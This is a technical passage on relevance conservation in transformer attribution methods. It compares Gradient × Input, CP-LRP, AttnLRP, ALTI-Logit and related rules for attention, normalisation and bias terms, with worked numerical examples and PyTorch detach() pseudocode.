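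The derivative of f with respect to xᵢ is 1/r − (x₁ + x₂)·xᵢ/(2r³), which is 0.045 for x₁ and −0.034 for x₂. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives the Gradient × Input scores. The alternative is to freeze the denominator by treating r as the constant 3.54 during the backward pass.

| Method | Score of x₁ = 3 | Score of x₂ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | +0.136 | −0.136 | 0 |
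| Gradient × Input with the denominator frozen | 0.849 | 1.131 | 1.98 |

The two methods differ in the ranking and signs of their scores as well as in the total. Gradient × Input ranks x₁ first and scores x₂ as evidence against the output, whereas freezing the denominator ranks x₂ first and gives both inputs positive scores. Rescaling the Gradient × Input scores can't make them add up to 1.98, because their sum is zero.

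The score is negative because f falls when x₂ rises slightly. Raising x₂ from 4 to 4.1 increases the numerator x₁ + x₂ by 1.4% but the denominator by 1.6%, so f drops from 1.980 to 1.976. The gradient describes this small change correctly, but it is a poor guide to how much x₂ contributes, because setting x₂ to zero lowers f to 1.41.

Setting x₁ to zero also lowers f to 1.41. By this test the two inputs matter equally, and the Shapley value with a zero baseline is 0.99 for each. Freezing the denominator therefore gets the total and the signs right here, but it gives x₂ more relevance than x₁ only because of the size of the numerators.

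If 3 and 4 were the two entries of one token's vector, the token's score would be 0 with ordinary gradients and 1.98 with the denominator frozen. With ordinary gradients, tokens would get their scores from whatever else the network adds, and their ranking could be close to arbitrary. Arras, Puri and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2 small in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), using sentences in which the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. Gradient × Input placed the verb's subject among the two highest-scoring tokens 26% of the time, compared with 28% for random scores. On Llama-3.2-1B it did somewhat better than chance, at 37% compared with 24%.

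Integrated Gradients conserves relevance in theory, but LayerNorm makes it hard to compute accurately. Along the straight line from a zero baseline to x, only the scale of the vector changes, so LayerNorm's output jumps almost at once to its final value and stays there. In the example with ε = 0.00001, 99.9% of the rise happens in the first fiftieth of the path. Mehri and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced steps, which can miss the jump entirely. They prove that for any fixed number of steps, the estimate for a LayerNorm goes to zero as ε does.

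Removing LayerNorm does not make gradients reliable in general. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching was no more accurate in versions of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. This method multiplies the gradient by the change in an internal activation to estimate the effect of replacing it. Its estimates are known to be poor in the main stream of vectors between blocks, and LayerNorm's vanishing derivatives had seemed a likely cause. The collapse still follows from the algebra, but other nonlinear parts of the network evidently cause large errors too.

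### Why attention heads gain or lose relevance

An attention head calculates its weights from the same tokens that it averages. Ali and colleagues leave out the value matrix, which they treat as a separate linear layer, so the head averages the token vectors directly:

yⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ.

Each matching score sᵢⱼ is proportional to both the vector xᵢ, which supplies the key, and the vector x′ⱼ, which supplies the query. In self-attention x and x′ are the same tokens, but rescaling x and x′ separately and adding the results is easier.

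If all the xᵢ grow by a small percentage, the output changes for two reasons. The averaged vectors grow, which contributes yⱼ and would conserve relevance on its own. The matching scores grow as well, so the softmax shifts weight toward the tokens that already had high scores. The weight aᵢⱼ changes at the rate aᵢⱼ(sᵢⱼ − Eⱼ[s]), where Eⱼ[s] is the average score under the head's own weights. This moves the output by

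Σᵢ aᵢⱼ(sᵢⱼ − Eⱼ[s])·xᵢ = Covⱼ(s, x),

the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors. Rescaling x′ⱼ changes the matching scores in the same way but leaves the averaged vectors alone, so it contributes the covariance a second time. Together,

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(s, x)ᵀ · ∂f/∂yⱼ.

This is Proposition 3.1. Ali and colleagues state it for centred inputs, where the scores and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights. The derivation above doesn't use this assumption, which they say mainly serves to give a simple equation, and the two extra terms in their appendix are already covariances. Taken literally, the assumption would also force the head's output to be zero, because that output is the average of the token vectors. The result does require queries and keys without bias terms.

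In a simple example, two heads each read two tokens with attention scores of 1 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The logit is the sum of one entry from each head's output.

| | Values of the two tokens | Head's output | Covariance | Relevance passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 and 1 | 3.19 | +0.59 | 4.37 |
| Head B | 1 and 4 | 1.81 | −0.59 | 0.63 |

Head A attends mostly to the token that raises the logit more, and it passes on 37% more relevance than it received. Head B attends mostly to the other token and passes on only about a third of what it received. Their true shares of the output are 64% and 36%, but the explanation gives them 87% and 13%. The two errors happen to cancel, so the total is still exactly 5.

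Ali and colleagues expect such covariances to be common because the matching scores are themselves computed from the token vectors. A head's covariance is zero if all its scores are equal, and almost zero if nearly all the weight is on one token, because then a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights. With two tokens, the covariance is at most about 0.22 times the difference between their values, but that can still be a large share of the output when the values partly cancel.

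The extra relevance reflects the tokens' real influence on the attention weights, but Gradient × Input adds it to the relevance from the value path, which already accounts for the whole output. To conserve relevance, a rule has to divide the output between the value path and the attention weights or assign all of it to one of them.

LayerNorm appears to distort the explanations more than attention does. Mehri and colleagues corrected the gradients of an image transformer, EVA2-S, then restored the ordinary gradient in one type of component at a time. They scored each version by how quickly predictions deteriorated when the parts of the image rated most relevant were removed. The fully corrected version scored 74.1. Restoring the ordinary gradient in attention lowered this to 68.0, and restoring it in LayerNorm lowered it to 55.3. Restoring it in both gave 63.6, which is better than restoring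 it in LayerNorm alone, so the effects of the two errors are not additive.

### Skip connections around a normalised block

Many language models use a pre-norm design, in which each block normalises its own input and a skip connection goes around both:

h′ = h + B(N(h)),

where N is the normalisation and B is attention or the feed-forward block. The addition itself conserves relevance, but the block doesn't, because everything it sends back has to pass through N.

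Let g be the gradient at h′. The relevance of h′ is the sum of the skip branch's share, h·g, and the block's share, B·g. The skip branch passes all of its share to h. The block's share, along with any surplus added by attention, falls to almost zero at N. The layer therefore passes on h·g instead of h′·g. In the earlier example, where the skip branch has a relevance of 3 and the block has −1, the total would rise from 2 to 3 because the layer loses the block's negative share.

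The final normalisation makes the problem worse. Suppose the vector (3, 4) from the RMSNorm example is the last hidden state, the sum of (1, 3) from the skip connection and (2, 1) from the last block. With the gradient (0.045, −0.034), the skip connection receives a score of −0.057 and the block +0.057. The block's own normalisation then reduces its share to zero. If this is the model's only block, the input scores sum to −0.057, although the logit is +1.98. Swapping the two vectors would change the sum to +0.057 but leave the logit the same.

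So the skip connection keeps the sum from being zero, but the sum is still a poor measure of the logit. It measures how the logit would change if the token embeddings grew while the blocks' normalised inputs stayed the same. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) trained a small model of attention blocks with LayerNorm and no skip connections, and it easily became insensitive to the scale of its input. In a full transformer, the skip connections worked against this, and the model offset their effect by making the attention outputs larger than the vectors they were added to. As a model becomes less sensitive to the scale of its input, the sum of its Gradient × Input scores approaches zero, however large the logit.

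BERT and other post-norm models normalise after adding the skip branch, so a layer computes N(h + B(h)) and both branches pass through the normalisation. If B conserved relevance, the total relevance at h would be almost zero. In practice, bias terms and attention covariances in B change this total, but the normalisation in the next layer down then cancels it.

Applying conserving rules to only some of a transformer's layers can reduce the total relevance to zero. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) warn in *HiLRP* that a single normalisation left with its ordinary gradient forces each token's relevance to sum to exactly zero, and the software reports no error. If no skip connection bypasses that normalisation, the conserving rules in the layers below preserve the zero all the way to the input. When the team applied AttnLRP to five image transformers containing layers for which it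 had no rules, the relevance summed to 0.00 times the logit on four of them and 3.08 times the logit on the fifth. On those four, the highest-scoring pixel still fell inside the pictured object in 80% to 93% of images, so the failure was not visible in the heatmaps.

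## Which rules restore conservation in attention and normalisation?

Attention heads and LayerNorm break conservation because the network computes the attention weights and the standard deviation from the same vectors that it averages or rescales. The simplest repair is to treat these quantities as constants during the backward pass. CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues) does this for both components. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues) does it for the standard deviation but also sends relevance to the attention weights.

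### Attention weights as constants

If the weights aᵢⱼ are constants, an attention head is just a linear layer, yⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ, and LRP's basic rule applies to it:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (aᵢⱼxᵢ / Σₘ aₘⱼxₘ) · R(yⱼ).

The division is entry by entry, and the value matrix again counts as a separate linear layer.

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 2 and 4. Its output is 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · 4 = 2.5. If the output's relevance is also 2.5, the first value receives 1.5 and the second 1.0. The second token receives 40% of the relevance despite having only 25% of the attention weight, because its value is larger.

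If these weights came from matching scores of 1.10 and 0, the head would pass on only 1.68 of the 2.5 units under ordinary Gradient × Input.

Because CP-LRP freezes the attention weights, queries and keys receive no relevance, and a token's score leaves out its effect on how the head distributes attention. For example, if a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens with values of 4 and 0, its output is 2 and the second token receives zero relevance. Without the second token, the head would give all its attention to the first and output 4. The second token therefore halved the output, but its relevance score doesn't reflect this. Achtibat and colleagues add that the method also can't be used to find important neurons inside the query and key layers.

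Arras and colleagues trace the idea behind CP-LRP to an earlier "signal-take-all" rule for recurrent networks, which gives all the relevance of a product to the signal and none to the gate that controls how much of the signal gets through. In attention, the values are the signal and the attention weights are the gate.

### The normalisation denominator as a constant

In LayerNorm, CP-LRP freezes the factor 1/√(ε + Var[x]). Subtracting the mean is already linear, so the whole operation becomes linear and the basic rule gives

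R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₘ xₘ(δₘⱼ − 1/N) · R(yⱼ),

where N is the number of entries in the vector. The frozen factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

For the vector (5, 3, 1), the mean is 3 and the first centred entry is 2. The three inputs contribute 3.33, −1 and −0.33 to that entry. If the first output has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive those amounts. Centring can therefore move relevance between the entries of a vector and change its sign, but the token's total relevance stays the same.

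RMSNorm has no centring step, so each entry keeps its relevance when the denominator is frozen. In the earlier example with the vector (3, 4), this gave scores of 0.849 and 1.131.

### Implementation with detach()

Neither rule needs its own code for the backward pass. Deep learning software records the operations of the forward pass and then works back through them with the chain rule. In PyTorch, the function `detach()` returns the same numbers without their record, so the backward pass treats them as constants. In pseudocode, CP-LRP is

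```
# in every attention head
A = softmax(Q @ K.T / sqrt(d))
Y = A.detach() @ V

# in every LayerNorm
s = sqrt(variance(x) + eps)
y = (x - mean(x)) / s.detach()

# explanation
logit.backward()
relevance = embeddings * embeddings.grad
```

The last line is ordinary Gradient × Input. `detach()` changes the derivatives but not the values computed in the forward pass, so the model's prediction and logit stay the same. With frozen attention weights, ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ is aᵢⱼ, so Gradient × Input gives xᵢ the fraction aᵢⱼxᵢ/yⱼ of yⱼ's relevance, as in the rule for attention heads.

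Ali and colleagues note that this runs at least as fast as standard Gradient × Input, and usually faster, because the software computes fewer derivatives. It also needs no stabiliser ε, because it never divides relevance by a neuron's output.

### Activation functions in the feed-forward block

These two changes leave one gap, because ordinary gradients don't follow the identity rule for smooth activation functions. With SiLU, the error can even reverse the sign of the relevance. At z = −2, with a gradient of 1 at the output, the identity rule would assign the input SiLU's output of −0.238, but Gradient × Input assigns it +0.182.

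According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations of LRP for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, omitted the activation rule and changed only the attention blocks. The original CP-LRP experiments therefore tested a method that still used ordinary gradients in the feed-forward activations. Mehri and colleagues found that this has little effect in practice, so it probably did not distort the results much. Eberle and others supplied the first complete implementation in 2023.

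The correction uses `detach()` again:

```
y = z * (g(z) / z).detach()
```

The output is still g(z), but its derivative is now the constant g(z)/z. Multiplying that derivative by z gives g(z), so the input receives all of the output's relevance. When z is zero, GELU and SiLU also output zero, so there is no relevance to pass on and the program can set the result to a constant zero.

### Why a product doubles the relevance

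To score queries and keys, a rule has to send some relevance to the attention weights. Applying the ε-rule twice, once with the weights held constant to reach the values and once with the values held constant to reach the weights, counts the same relevance twice. In the example, the values receive 1.5 and 1.0, and so do the weights, so 2.5 units of relevance become 5.

This happens because each application alone passes on the full relevance of the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) showed in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the basic rule does not generally conserve relevance in a product of two matrices. Achtibat and colleagues extend the result to the ε-rule and prove that the total roughly doubles. Gradient × Input produces the same doubling for any product.

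AttnLRP avoids it by working in two steps. The head's output is a sum of terms aᵢⱼvᵢ, here 1.5 and 1.0, and the ε-rule divides the relevance among these terms. The uniform rule then splits each term's relevance equally between its two factors. Together, the steps give an attention weight the relevance

R(aᵢⱼ) = Σₚ aᵢⱼvᵢₚ / (2yⱼₚ + ε) · R(yⱼₚ),

where p runs over the entries of the value vector. For a value entry vᵢₚ, the sum runs over the receiving tokens j instead. The 2 in the denominator is what restores conservation.

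An equal split is not the only possibility. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, divide the relevance of an element-wise product in proportion to the size of its factors. For 0.75 · 2, the weight would get 0.75/2.75 of the relevance and the value would get 2/2.75. Applying each rule to the example gives:

| Rule | First value | Second value | First weight | Second weight | Sum |
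|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| ε-rule on both factors | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| AttnLRP's uniform rule | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| In proportion to the factors | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

Three of the four rules conserve relevance, but the proportional rule has a defect: its result depends on the arbitrary scaling of the weight matrices. Doubling the value matrix and halving the output matrix that follows it leaves the model's predictions unchanged but moves relevance from the attention weights to the values. CP-LRP and the uniform rule don't have this problem.

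### Two justifications for the equal split

Achtibat and colleagues derive the uniform rule from a Taylor expansion and again from the Shapley value.

The Taylor expansion is taken at the actual input. For a product of N factors, each factor times the product's derivative with respect to that factor equals the whole product, so the terms add up to N times the output and a constant has to make up the difference. For 0.75 · 2, the two terms are 1.5 each, and the constant is −1.5. Dropping the constant and scaling the terms to add up to the output gives each factor half of it, or 0.75. Dividing the constant equally between the factors gives the same result, 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 for each.

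The Shapley argument starts with both factors at zero. Switching on one factor leaves the product at zero, and then switching on the other produces the entire output. Each factor comes last in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. With N factors, each gets 1/N of the credit.

Both derivations are correct, but they don't show that the equal split is right for attention. In the Taylor version, the constant is as large as the product, so the linear terms are a poor approximation and the result depends on how the constant is handled. The Shapley version assumes that an attention weight can be switched off by itself, but the weights in a real head sum to 1, so lowering one raises the others.

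AttnLRP then propagates relevance from the attention weights through the softmax to the matching scores, using a rule that does not conserve relevance exactly. Each matching score is a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP applies the uniform rule again and assigns half of the score's relevance to each.

The rule also matters in Llama 2's feed-forward blocks, which compute SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x, where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. AttnLRP splits each entry's relevance equally between the two branches. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such blocks, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by freezing the SiLU branch and assigning all the relevance to the other branch.

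### Deriving the identity rule for normalisation

CP-LRP treats the denominator in normalisation as a constant, which started as a practical fix. Achtibat and colleagues derive this treatment from deep Taylor decomposition. They apply the ε-rule to the mean subtraction and consider only the division, fⱼ(x) = xⱼ/g(x), where g(x) is the standard deviation or the root mean square.

An expansion at the actual input is useless, because the constant term absorbs nearly all the relevance. That is the relevance collapse of ordinary gradients. They therefore expand around the zero vector. The derivative of fⱼ with respect to any other entry xᵢ is proportional to xⱼ, so it vanishes there. Only xⱼ itself is left, and if the constant term also goes to xⱼ, it receives everything:

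R(xⱼ) = R(fⱼ).

This is the identity rule, and it agrees with freezing the denominator. But the expansion it is derived from can be inaccurate. At the zero vector the denominator is √ε, so for the RMSNorm example with ε = 0.00001, the linear term for x₁ = 3 is about 949, while the actual output is 0.849, and the constant has to cancel almost all of the linear term. The rule follows from choosing a particular reference point and assigning the constant to xⱼ. Sixt and Landgraf criticised this kind of freedom in deep Taylor decomposition generally.

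The better argument for the identity rule is that it conserves relevance and is simple to apply. It is still used, for example in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies it to LayerNorm and RMSNorm in models that take both images and text.

### AttnLRP as a modified Gradient × Input

The original software for AttnLRP replaces PyTorch's backward function in every layer. Arras and colleagues found that changing a few operations in the forward pass is enough. For the attention product, the change is

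```
P = A @ V
Y = 0.5 * P + (0.5 * P).detach()
```

The two halves add up to the original product, so the forward pass gives the same result. The backward pass differentiates only the first half, so the derivatives with respect to A and V are half as large. Gradient × Input then gives each factor half the relevance it would otherwise receive, as the uniform rule requires.

Normalisation and activation functions need the same changes as in CP-LRP. Linear layers need no changes. The softmax needs none either, because AttnLRP's rule for it is identical to Gradient × Input. Arras and colleagues prove each of these equivalences. They also show that the z⁺-rule, which is useful in image models, can be implemented by computing the positive contributions normally and multiplying them by a detached ratio that restores the original output.

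Their version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. It also lets users check that the modified model produces the same logits as the original. This check would catch a mistake that changed the forward pass, but not a missing `detach()`.

### Earlier versions of LRP for attention

Ding and colleagues applied LRP to a recurrent translation model with attention before transformers were in common use. They required the relevance of the context words to sum to the value of the neuron under study. They ignored activation functions, reasoning that LRP doesn't depend on them, and did not discuss the softmax separately. Achtibat and colleagues list the method as violating conservation in attention products, assuming it applies the basic rule to both factors. But Ding and colleagues' rule for element-wise products does conserve relevance,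 so whether the criticism holds depends on how one reads their treatment of the weighted sum.

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used LRP to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already produced. They chose LRP because it conserves relevance, so the two contributions can be read as shares of a whole. They kept only positive contributions because they saw unreasonable patterns in heatmaps when negative ones were included. For the softmax, LayerNorm and skip connections, they used a Taylor expansion and divided its constant term equally among the inputs.

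Achtibat and colleagues conclude that this method, too, doubles relevance in the attention product. If they are right, scaling the final scores to sum to 1 would not correct their proportions, because relevance that passed through an attention product would count twice, while relevance that bypassed it through a skip connection would count once.

Dividing the constant equally also causes numerical instability. It can assign relevance to a matching score that is almost zero, and the next rule down divides by that score. This produces huge relevances of opposite sign, which further layers can amplify. Applying the identity rule to the softmax has the same problem. Achtibat and colleagues tried both options on one example text with Llama 2-7b, using AttnLRP's rules everywhere else, and relevances reached about 10¹⁵ in size. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, relevances stayed between −4 and 4. Achtibat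 and colleagues also report similar instabilities in preliminary experiments and left the older methods out of their benchmarks.

Chefer and colleagues restored conservation by adding a normalisation step. Wherever two sets of activations u and v meet, in an attention product or a skip connection, they first compute relevances Rᵘ and Rᵛ with the basic rule. They then rescale each set. If Sᵘ and Sᵛ are the two sums and S is the relevance that arrived from above, the new relevances of u are

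R̄ᵘ = Rᵘ · |Sᵘ| / (|Sᵘ| + |Sᵛ|) · S / Sᵘ,

and those of v follow the same formula with u and v exchanged. The new sums always add up to S.

In an attention product, Sᵘ and Sᵛ both equal S, so the step halves every score. In the example, it gives 0.75 and 0.5 to the weights and the same to the values, as AttnLRP does. Achtibat and colleagues object that the normalisation doesn't fit deep Taylor decomposition, but for this operation the two methods produce the same scores and differ only in their justification.

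The step does change the explanation in skip connections. Chefer and colleagues wanted to prevent very large scores of opposite sign, and their formula guarantees that neither branch's total is negative or larger than the whole. But the formula also makes a block that lowered the output appear to have raised it, as does the absolute-value rule of Otsuki and colleagues.

The final scores in Chefer and colleagues' method don't sum to the logit. They multiply each attention weight's relevance by its gradient, keep the positive results, average them over heads and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. Each token's score comes from that final product, so conservation holds only in an intermediate step.

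### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that starts from the skip connections in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. In a pre-norm language model, the last token's final vector is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks at that position. Each logit is a linear function of that vector, so it splits exactly into one contribution from the embedding and one from each block.

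The method then divides each attention block's contribution among the block's input token vectors. Like CP-LRP, it treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, so the block's output is a sum of one term per token plus a bias.

These token vectors already contain information from other tokens, so the method also estimates how much each input token contributed to them. For each layer, it builds a matrix giving the proportion of each token's vector that came from each vector in the layer below. Multiplying these matrices gives the proportions that came from each input token. In an example from the paper, two intermediate vectors contribute 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6.

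One weakness is that a single proportion covers a whole vector. If "upon" supplied half of a vector but nothing in the direction that affects the logit, it would still receive half the credit. LRP can distinguish a token's share of the vector from its effect on the logit because it tracks each entry separately.

ALTI-Logit also stops at the feed-forward blocks. It scores each block's contribution to the logit but doesn't trace that score back to the tokens. Arras and colleagues point out that, leaving bias terms aside, the logit equals the sum of the token scores and the feed-forward scores. The token scores alone can therefore add up to far less than the logit, or to more.

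| Method | What it freezes | What adds up | What gets no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Nothing explicitly; it skips activation functions | Each element-wise product; attention is disputed | Nothing by design |
| Voita and colleagues | Nothing | Linear layers; Achtibat and colleagues say attention products double | Negative contributions |
| Chefer and colleagues | Nothing | Relevance between layers, after rescaling, but not the final scores | Evidence against the prediction, in the final scores |
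| CP-LRP | Attention weights and normalisation denominators | Every step except bias terms | Queries and keys |
| AttnLRP | Normalisation denominators | Every step except bias terms and the softmax | Influence through the denominators |
| ALTI-Logit | Attention weights and normalisation denominators | Token scores plus feed-forward scores, except bias terms | Queries, keys and tokens' influence through feed-forward blocks |

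## Why do the scores still not add up exactly?

Ali and colleagues tested whether CP-LRP conserves relevance in practice. They trained one transformer to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset and another to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, each divided into patches. For every example, they plotted the model's output against the sum of the relevance scores, so exact conservation would put all the points on the diagonal. CP-LRP's points lay close to it, unlike those of Gradient × Input, whose sums on MNIST tended to fall as the output rose.

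With CP-LRP, the relevance scores still didn't quite sum to the model's output. Ali and colleagues call the breaks "mild" and say they are "likely" due to biases in the linear layers, but they report neither a conservation ratio nor a test of this explanation. Positional encodings can't be responsible, because the sums covered embeddings that already included them. Biases are a good guess, and some algebra shows how large their effect must be.

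### How a bias absorbs relevance

Take a neuron with a bias, z = Σ xᵢwᵢ + b. LRP's basic rule gives each input the fraction xᵢwᵢ/z of the neuron's relevance R. Since b is part of z, the fractions no longer add up to 1, and the inputs together receive

Σ Rᵢ = (z − b)/z · R.

The remaining (b/z) · R falls to the bias and reaches no input. This is bias absorption.

Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron. With b = +1, z is 4, so the inputs receive three quarters of the neuron's relevance and the bias absorbs the rest. If the neuron's relevance is 4, the inputs get 2 and 1, and the bias gets 1. With b = −1, z is 2, so the inputs receive one and a half times the neuron's relevance. If that relevance is 2, the inputs still get 2 and 1, for a total of 3. "Absorption" is a slightly misleading word for this case because the bias has a relevance of −1.

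The fraction grows without limit as z approaches zero. With b = −2.9, z is 0.1 and the inputs receive 30 times the neuron's relevance, so a relevance of 2 would become scores of 40 and 20. But under the basic rule, a neuron's relevance is its value times the gradient, so a neuron with a value of 0.1 normally has little relevance. If the gradient is 1, its relevance is 0.1 and its inputs get 2 and 1 as before. The scores become very large only when another rule gives substantial relevance to a neuron whose value is almost zero.

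Like the bias, the stabiliser in the ε-rule absorbs some of the relevance. With both present, the inputs receive the fraction (z − b)/(z + ε · sign(z)). For z = 4 and ε = 0.001, the stabiliser absorbs about one part in 4,000. *Playing the Network Backward* treats both as exits where a path stops before it reaches an input. Arras and colleagues warn that the choice of ε is somewhat arbitrary. If Ali and colleagues used their own `detach()` method in their test, the stabiliser did not affect the result.

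Other rules treat biases differently. *Playing the Network Backward* gives a version of the z⁺-rule in which only a positive bias enters the denominator, so biases can reduce the total relevance but never increase it. With contributions of 2 and 1, for example, a bias of +1 still absorbs a quarter of the relevance, but a bias of −1 absorbs none.

### The exact size of the mismatch

Following these fractions through a deep network would be tedious, but there is a simple formula for the total. Suppose the backward pass freezes the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and the ratio g(z)/z of every activation function. The network then consists only of additions and multiplications by constants. Doubling all the inputs and all the biases together would double the output, so the argument for bias-free ReLU networks applies again, with the biases counted as extra inputs:

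f = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ b · ∂f/∂b.

The first sum is the total relevance of the inputs. The mismatch is therefore

f − Σ Rᵢ = Σ b · ∂f/∂b,

where the sum runs over every bias in the network, including the learned shift in LayerNorm. Biases in the query and key layers contribute nothing, because the attention weights are frozen.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved the first equation for ReLU networks in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Mehri and colleagues extended the equation to transformers. Their version freezes the same quantities and splits the gradient equally between the two branches of a gated feed-forward block.

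The small network used earlier to illustrate LRP had three hidden neurons without biases, an output of 5, and input scores of 7 and −2. If h₂ gets a bias of +1 and the output neuron a bias of −2, the output becomes 2 + 4 − 2 = 4, but the derivatives don't change, so the inputs still score 7 and −2. Both biases have a derivative of 1, so they score 1 and −2. Adding their total of −1 to the inputs' total of 5 gives the new output, 4.

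If the output bias had been −1, the two biases would have cancelled and the input scores would have matched the output exactly. A conservation ratio can therefore be close to 1 even when the biases are important.

### FullGrad and the missing number

Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient representation includes the bias scores in the explanation, with one score for each input and one for each bias. For the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where Gradient × Input left the whole output unexplained, it assigns 1 to the outer constant and 0 to the inner one. The scores now sum to the output, and they correctly show that the output does not depend on x near x = 2.

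Bias terms are also why scores for the inputs alone are not enough. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant, D + 1 numbers in total. If the scores may depend only on the linear formula that applies around the input, D scores cannot in general hold all this information. For example, Gradient × Input gives identical scores for two models that differ only in their final bias, even if one model's output is 100 higher than the other's.

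For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combined the bias scores into a single heatmap, also named FullGrad. They took absolute values, rescaled each layer's map, enlarged it to the size of the image and added the results. They acknowledge that the heatmap no longer sums to the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the heatmap also leaves out the bias scores of fully connected layers. Only the separate scores therefore add up exactly, and they form a long list that is hard to read.

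A transformer layer adds the same bias vector at every token position, so one could calculate a bias score for each position and add it to that token's relevance. The token scores would then sum to the output. But a vector deep in the network contains information from many tokens, so a bias score at the position of "superb" may have little to do with that word.

### Were biases really the cause?

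The formula makes it easy to check Ali and colleagues' explanation. Deep learning software already calculates ∂f/∂b during training, so the bias scores require only one more multiplication. For each example, one would subtract Σ b · ∂f/∂b from the gap between the output and the relevance sum. If only rounding error remained, biases would account for the whole gap.

Activation functions could explain some of the gap, because the original CP-LRP experiments left them with ordinary gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a smooth activation function then acts like a hidden bias. Near a given value z, they write the function as its slope times z plus a constant. This constant is −0.197 for SiLU at z = 1 and always zero for ReLU.

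With these hidden biases included, the complete formula for the original version of CP-LRP is

f − Σ Rᵢ = Σ b · ∂f/∂b + Σ (g(z) − z · g′(z)) · ∂f/∂a,

where g is the activation function, g′ its slope and a = g(z) its output. The second sum is zero for a network with ReLU, but generally not for one with GELU, the activation function in BERT. Ali and colleagues' explanation is thus plausible but perhaps incomplete.

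Mehri and colleagues measured the mismatch on seven image transformers as the absolute difference between the output and the sum of the scores, averaged over 100 images.

| Method | Average error | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 8.3 | 1.3 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary gradients with bias scores | 11.0 | 6.7 | 19.8 |
| CP-LRP | 216.1 | 7.8 | 1,233.1 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 2.2 | 38.2 |
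| Corrected gradients with bias scores | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row confirms the formula, since no relevance is missing once the gradients are corrected and every bias has a score. Bias scores alone don't help, because ordinary gradients still lose relevance in LayerNorm. The low error of Gradient × Input doesn't show that it conserves relevance, because if all its scores were zero, the error would equal the size of the output.

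CP-LRP had large errors on these models, the largest on EVA2-S, which has gated feed-forward blocks. The original CP-LRP has no rule for these blocks, and ordinary gradients double the relevance there. AttnLRP, which has such a rule, had an error of only 2.2 on the same model. But gating may not be the only cause, since Mehri and colleagues ran DecompX, another decomposition method, without its bias terms and its error on EVA2-S was 911. Their comparison does not include corrected gradients without bias scores, which would have isolated the effect of the biases.

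These errors are a poor measure of how well the scores rank the inputs. In the EVA2-S deletion test described earlier, leaving out the bias scores lowered the result only from 74.1 to 73.9. Using ordinary gradients in the activation functions lowered it to 74.0. The mismatch mainly matters to someone who wants to read the scores as shares of the logit.

### What to do with the bias's share

One solution is to count the bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1, as Bach and colleagues did when they introduced LRP. The bias then receives its own relevance, and the layer conserves the total. Achtibat and colleagues also regard the bias's relevance as preserved rather than lost.

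Adding an extra neuron only changes how relevance is counted, and it can make any method appear to conserve relevance. Srinivas and Fleuret define an implicit bias as whatever the input gradients leave unexplained, so the total is correct by definition. By this standard, even ordinary gradients conserve relevance in LayerNorm, with over 99% of it assigned to a bias. Achtibat and colleagues don't consider that result meaningful. The extra neuron is useful only if the explanation also includes how much relevance it received.

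The bias's share of the relevance can also be divided equally among the inputs. The LRP rule in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) includes a bias factor that controls this. Setting the factor to 1 divides the bias's share among the inputs, and setting it to 0 leaves that share with the bias.

The last option is to omit the bias from the denominator and divide all the relevance in proportion to the inputs' contributions. The table applies these options to a neuron with contributions of 2 and 1, assuming that its relevance equals its value z.

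| Bias | Relevance to divide | Bias as an extra neuron | Bias divided equally | Bias omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 2 and 1, bias +1 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2.67 and 1.33 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 and 1, bias −1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.33 and 0.67 |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | 2 and 1, bias −2.9 | 0.55 and −0.45 | 0.07 and 0.03 |
| −4 | −1 | 2 and 1, bias −4 | 0 and −1 | −0.67 and −0.33 |

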